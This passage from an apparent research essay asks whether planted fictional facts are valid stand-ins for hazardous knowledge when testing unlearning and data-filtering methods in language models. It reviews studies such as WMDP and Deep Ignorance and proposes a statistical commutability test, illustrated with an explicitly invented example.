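A good method's chance of passing depends on the number of facts. Suppose that after retraining, the original model scores 95% and the clean model 30%, with 1,000 independent facts in part B at each dose. The standard error of the fraction removed is about three points, so the researcher needs a measured value of about 95% to be 95% confident that the true fraction is at least 90%. A method that removed everything would pass about 94% of the time for a single dose and format. With 100 facts, the standard error is about ten points and the measured value would have to be above 106%, so even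 a perfect method would usually fail.

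## Whether results on planted proxies hold for real hazardous knowledge

Suppose a developer plants documents about invented algae, applies an unlearning method, and finds that the model has lost 95% of what it had learned about the algae. The developer would like to conclude that the method would remove dangerous biology just as well. Similarly, an auditor whose test detected facts planted in 16 copies would like to conclude that the test would detect dangerous facts. Both conclusions assume that hazardous knowledge responds to the method or the test as the planted facts did. Clinical chemists call this property commutability and test for it.

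### Where planted and hazardous knowledge may differ

The developer wrote and counted the planted documents, but real hazardous knowledge comes from many authors, and some of it sits in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from scraps of it in English web pages. A filter for hazardous text has to find similar scraps, and filters make mistakes. According to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, one classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

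Missing labels can change which removal method looks best. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models that store each sensitive subject in a separate module, which the developer can later switch off. When every document had a label, deleting the sensitive documents before training worked best. When only half of the data had labels, the filtered model predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the modular model. A developer can label every planted document, so a test on planted facts would not show this reversal unless the developer hid some of the labels.

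Hazardous knowledge also overlaps with ordinary science. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes the two as sharing vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) measured how unlearning affects safe knowledge that borders on the hazardous kind, using 100 biology questions written by a language model. After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 57.6% on the broad exam MMLU, down from 58.7%, but its score on the bordering questions fell from 98% to 47%. No expert checked these questions, and the starting score of 98% suggests that they were easy, but neither problem explains such a large drop. Invented algae have much looser ties to real biology, so a method could remove knowledge of them with far less damage.

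A model can't infer the randomly drawn colour of an invented pigment, but it might well infer a missing step in a real procedure from textbook chemistry, just as models sometimes complete passages they never trained on. Iofinova and Alistarh mention earlier work in which unlearning methods had trouble with facts that follow from other facts. Some questions in the alga design combine two documents, but a strong model can reason through more steps than that using a whole chemistry course.

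Some practical skill is never written down, such as recognising from experience that a laboratory procedure is going wrong. Neither planted text nor most tests can represent it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that even the standard question set on hazardous biology tests factual knowledge, while real risk may also depend on interpreting images and using tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering also seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

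Most researchers test proxies on small models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### Invented and real knowledge side by side

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, used a benchmark called GEMMU to directly compare unlearning of planted knowledge with unlearning of knowledge from pretraining. They used two models that take both images and text, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models already knew certain real faces and landmarks from pretraining, and the researchers fine-tuned them on invented people and landmarks. They then applied the same unlearning method with the same settings to each group. Performance on the invented subjects collapsed within the first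 epoch, or pass over the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, because some methods hardly worked and others ruined the model.

*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in side effects. Unlearning 50 fictional people, added by fine-tuning, lowered a 13-billion-parameter model's score on a general test of image understanding by at most about 10%. Unlearning 20 celebrities lowered it by over 90%. The true difference is probably smaller, because the model knew these celebrities especially well and the score is sensitive to the set-up. In another of the paper's comparisons, changing only which parts of the model the method could update lowered the score from 71 to 49.

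Both experiments changed two things at once. The subjects were fictional, and the models learned them late, in fine-tuning. The table shows the four combinations of real or fictional subjects learned early or late.

| | Added by fine-tuning | Learned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | Fictional people and landmarks in GEMMU and PULSE | Planted items, such as the Hubble biographies |
| Real | Real facts from after the end of pretraining | Real faces and landmarks in GEMMU and PULSE; hazardous knowledge |

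Facts planted in pretraining are learned at the same stage as real knowledge, but they are still invented. A researcher could measure how much this matters by comparing planted fictions with real facts that appeared about as often in the corpus.

Chew and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, and it mostly concerns timing. For facts added by fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning and loses nothing the model knew then. For facts from pretraining, no such earlier version exists. Suppose the score on the target facts has to fall by γ, and that it changes by at most K per unit of movement in the weights. The weights must then move a distance of at least γ/K. If every movement of size d costs the retained knowledge at least (μ/2) × d² − ε₀ × d, then

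loss of retained knowledge ≥ μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

Here μ measures how steeply the damage to the retained knowledge grows, and ε₀ limits how much a small change could improve that knowledge. The bound is positive only if ε₀ is small enough. With μ = 2, K = 1 and ε₀ = 0.1, the damage is at least 0.2 when the target score is lowered by 0.5, and at least 0.9 when it is lowered by 1.

The argument here depends mostly on an assumption about how hard facts are to remove, which Chew and colleagues call strong. The assumption applies to real and invented facts alike. If it holds, an invented fact planted in pretraining would also be hard to remove, which is a reason to plant early. We can't infer from it whether a real fact would be harder to remove.

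Results from image models may not carry over to text models either. After RMU, one of the models in GEMMU answered only 2% of questions correctly when the subject was pictured, but 84% when the subject was named. RMU had mostly broken the link between the picture and the knowledge, and a text model has no such link. For text, the closest evidence is Deeb and Roger's comparison of fine-tuned birthdays with facts from pretraining, which also changed both things at once.

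### WMDP and the Deep Ignorance models

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions that many researchers use to measure hazardous knowledge. The questions cover material that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) notes that WMDP made public a kind of evaluation that only private laboratories could run before. Even if planted data about algae predicted WMDP results perfectly, WMDP would still differ from knowledge that is actually dangerous.

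WMDP scores also overstate what models know. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50%, so they could hardly have told from the full set whether it knew the answers or was just good at guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For a second set of 1,076 questions, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the others. Planted questions with randomly drawn answers avoid this problem.

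O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge if it never trains on such material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To build the filter, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 biology documents that come with WMDP. The filter flagged every training document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the corpus in the main stage of training. The strict version deleted all flagged documents. A milder version, used only in the last stage, passed them to a classifier and restored the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the questions with separately rated answers, the filtered models scored at chance.

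The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the WMDP biology documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and report more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but did not restore the missing biology in the filtered models.

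This is much closer to the real hazard than invented algae, and it is good evidence for filtering. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information when the prompt contained it, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. They also note that someone who can fine-tune for 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. Finding good training text may be harder, since WMDP and its documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

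O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the WMDP documents with false information and added the result to the training data. They hoped to make the models harder to retrain, but fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. They suspect that the documents, despite their false information, made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. Documents about invented algae that include real biology as background could have the same effect, so a developer who plants them should compare the WMDP scores of the planted model and its paired clean model.

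### Medicine, biology and Spanish as stand-ins

Several other groups used a harmless real subject as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, usually because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Medicine has ready-made exams, and biology is close enough to medicine to reveal collateral damage. They removed individual medical tokens rather than whole documents. The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed.

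Shilov and colleagues used localization, which directs what a model learns about a subject into a small set of weights and then sets those weights to zero. They removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, and biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In one Spanish experiment, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, and the weights that remained had learned about as much Spanish as ordinary training on 1 million tokens would teach. They warn that their results on small models and harmless subjects don't show that localization would remove dangerous capabilities.

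Roland and colleagues come closest to testing one set of methods on both synthetic and real material. They trained modular models on synthetic children's stories, where the "hazards" were topics such as alien encounters, and found that switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering. They found the same for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. This is encouraging, but the model for the real subjects was about 30 times as large, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the material. Roland and colleagues also expect that no method can cleanly separate capabilities that overlap heavily.

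Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine in *DETER*. They filtered out medical documents and, in some models, also raised the loss on some of those documents at intervals throughout pretraining, which is called suppression here. They then measured how much medical text a model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion parameters, a model needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression.

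Researchers have thus measured how long filtering alone resists retraining on three different subjects:

| Experiment | Parameters | Subject removed | Sign of recovery | Tokens until recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical papers matches the unfiltered model | 0.10 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Loss on Wikipedia biology matches the unfiltered model | 85 to 92 million |
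| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | WMDP biology | Score on WMDP questions | Resisted about 300 million |

The figures differ by a factor of at least several hundred. Model size can't explain this, since the smallest model isn't the quickest to recover. The measure of recovery probably matters a lot. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on web pages but tested on medical papers, and a model may improve on those quickly just by learning how such papers are written. The Wikipedia models already knew the style, so they had to learn the biology to improve. Whatever the reason, resistance measured on one proxy doesn't predict resistance on another, let alone on real hazardous knowledge.

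### A commutability test for proxies

The laboratory test for commutability needs real samples that are safe to measure, and harmless specialist subjects such as medicine can play that part. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Train a model on a corpus that contains planted fictions, several harmless specialist subjects, and the material that WMDP covers.
2. Train clean versions without each kind of material. For WMDP, a filtered model like those of O'Brien and colleagues would do, although the filter also removes some harmless text.
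3. Apply several unlearning methods to each kind of material, and calculate the fraction of the knowledge that each method removes.
4. Plot the fraction removed from the harmless subjects against the fraction removed from the fictions, with one point per method, and fit a line.
5. Draw a prediction interval around the line, which should contain 95% of further results on harmless subjects.
6. Check whether the results on WMDP fall inside it.

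For n methods, the interval at a given x is

predicted y ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where x̄ is the average removal from the fictions, s is the typical distance of the points from the line, and t comes from a standard table and depends on n.

The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Method | Removed from planted fictions | Removed from harmless subjects | 95% prediction interval | Removed from WMDP knowledge |
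|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 17% | 2–26% | 12% |
| B | 30% | 17% | 10–32% | 18% |
| C | 40% | 25% | 17–39% | 22% |
| D | 50% | 39% | 24–46% | 30% |
| E | 60% | 46% | 31–53% | 37% |
| F | 70% | 46% | 38–60% | 40% |
| G | 80% | 52% | 45–67% | 33% |
| H | 90% | 66% | 51–75% | 35% |

The fitted line is y = 0.7x, so the methods remove about 70% as much from real subjects as from fictions. If WMDP behaved like the harmless subjects, a developer could correct for this by multiplying the fiction results by 0.7. This roughly works for methods A to F, but G and H, the two that a developer would most want to use, remove far less WMDP knowledge than the line predicts. All eight WMDP results also lie below the line, which suggests that the fictions make every method look somewhat too good. The fictions would therefore fail as a stand-in for WMDP, but they could still help to screen out weak methods,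 since no method that did badly on them did well on WMDP.

The interval is much wider when there are few methods. With eight methods t is 2.4, but with three it is 12.7, and almost any result would fall inside the interval. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) has part of the necessary design, because it applies three unlearning methods to WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels in the same two models. It would also need planted fictions and more methods, preferably not close variants of one another. None of the experiments described above includes all three kinds of material.

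The researcher also has to tune each method separately. On one model in GEMMU, RMU clearly beat a method called KL Min at one learning rate but lost to it by a wide margin at a rate five times as high. If all the methods shared one setting, the points in the plot would partly reflect which methods that setting suited.

Filtering can be tested the same way, but this takes far more compute because every filter needs a new pretraining run. Since WMDP is also a proxy, a pass would justify using planted fictions to predict only WMDP results, not results on more dangerous knowledge. A government laboratory with a secret set of truly hazardous questions could run step 6 on them and publish only whether the results fell inside the interval.

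### Why failure counts for more than success

Proxies are useful even without such a test. Researchers can publish the planted documents about algae along with the models, so others can repeat the work. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, chose not to release the documents their filter removed. A proxy can also expose a method that doesn't work. If a method can't remove isolated facts when the developer has every document about them, it is unlikely to remove knowledge that is spread over thousands of documents and tied to the rest of biology.

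The objection is that success on a proxy shows little, because a proxy is usually easier than the hazard in most important ways. Even success on WMDP can mean little. Diamant and colleagues applied two methods, RMU and simNPO, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and both lowered its WMDP biology score to about 25%, which is chance. When they tried hard to extract the answers, the model scored 28% after RMU and 60% after simNPO.

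An invented example shows how unequal the two kinds of evidence can be. Suppose a developer gives a new method a 20% chance of working on the real hazard. A method that works there would pass an easy proxy 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would still pass 70% of the time. Then

chance that it works, after a pass = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70) = 25%

chance that it works, after a failure = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30) = 4%

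Passing the proxy test barely changes the developer's opinion of a method, but failing it is a good reason to drop the method. Suppose the developer makes the proxy harder, with more varied documents and closer ties to real science, so that only 10% of useless methods pass. After a pass, the chance that the method works on real hazardous knowledge then rises to 70%. But a harder proxy may also reject some methods that would have worked.

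Roland and colleagues used a synthetic test as a screen. A method called DEMix did badly on the children's stories, so they left it out of the main experiments on real subjects. That was sensible, but their results can't show whether DEMix would also have done badly on the real subjects.

Failure on a planted proxy does not imply failure on real hazardous knowledge when the proxy is harder in some respect. For example, every target in the Hubble unlearning test had the highest dose. A method could fail there and still remove a hazardous fact that appeared in a few documents with a distinctive vocabulary. Similarly, an audit that misses facts planted at four copies may easily find hazardous knowledge that appeared in a thousand training documents.

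A method may also rely on something the proxy lacks. Text about the invented algae can't test a filter that looks for hazardous words, because it contains none. RMU might also handle a coherent subject such as virology better than a list of random facts.

Results from small models can also mislead. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, with 113 million parameters, retraining took only three times as long with suppression as with filtering alone. At 1 billion parameters, it took 20 times as long. A developer who had tested only the small model might have decided that suppression wasn't worth the trouble.

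Before rejecting a method because it failed on a proxy, a developer should check that the planted facts had no more copies than the hazardous ones probably have, that the proxy gave the method the inputs it needs, and that the tests covered more than one setting and model size.
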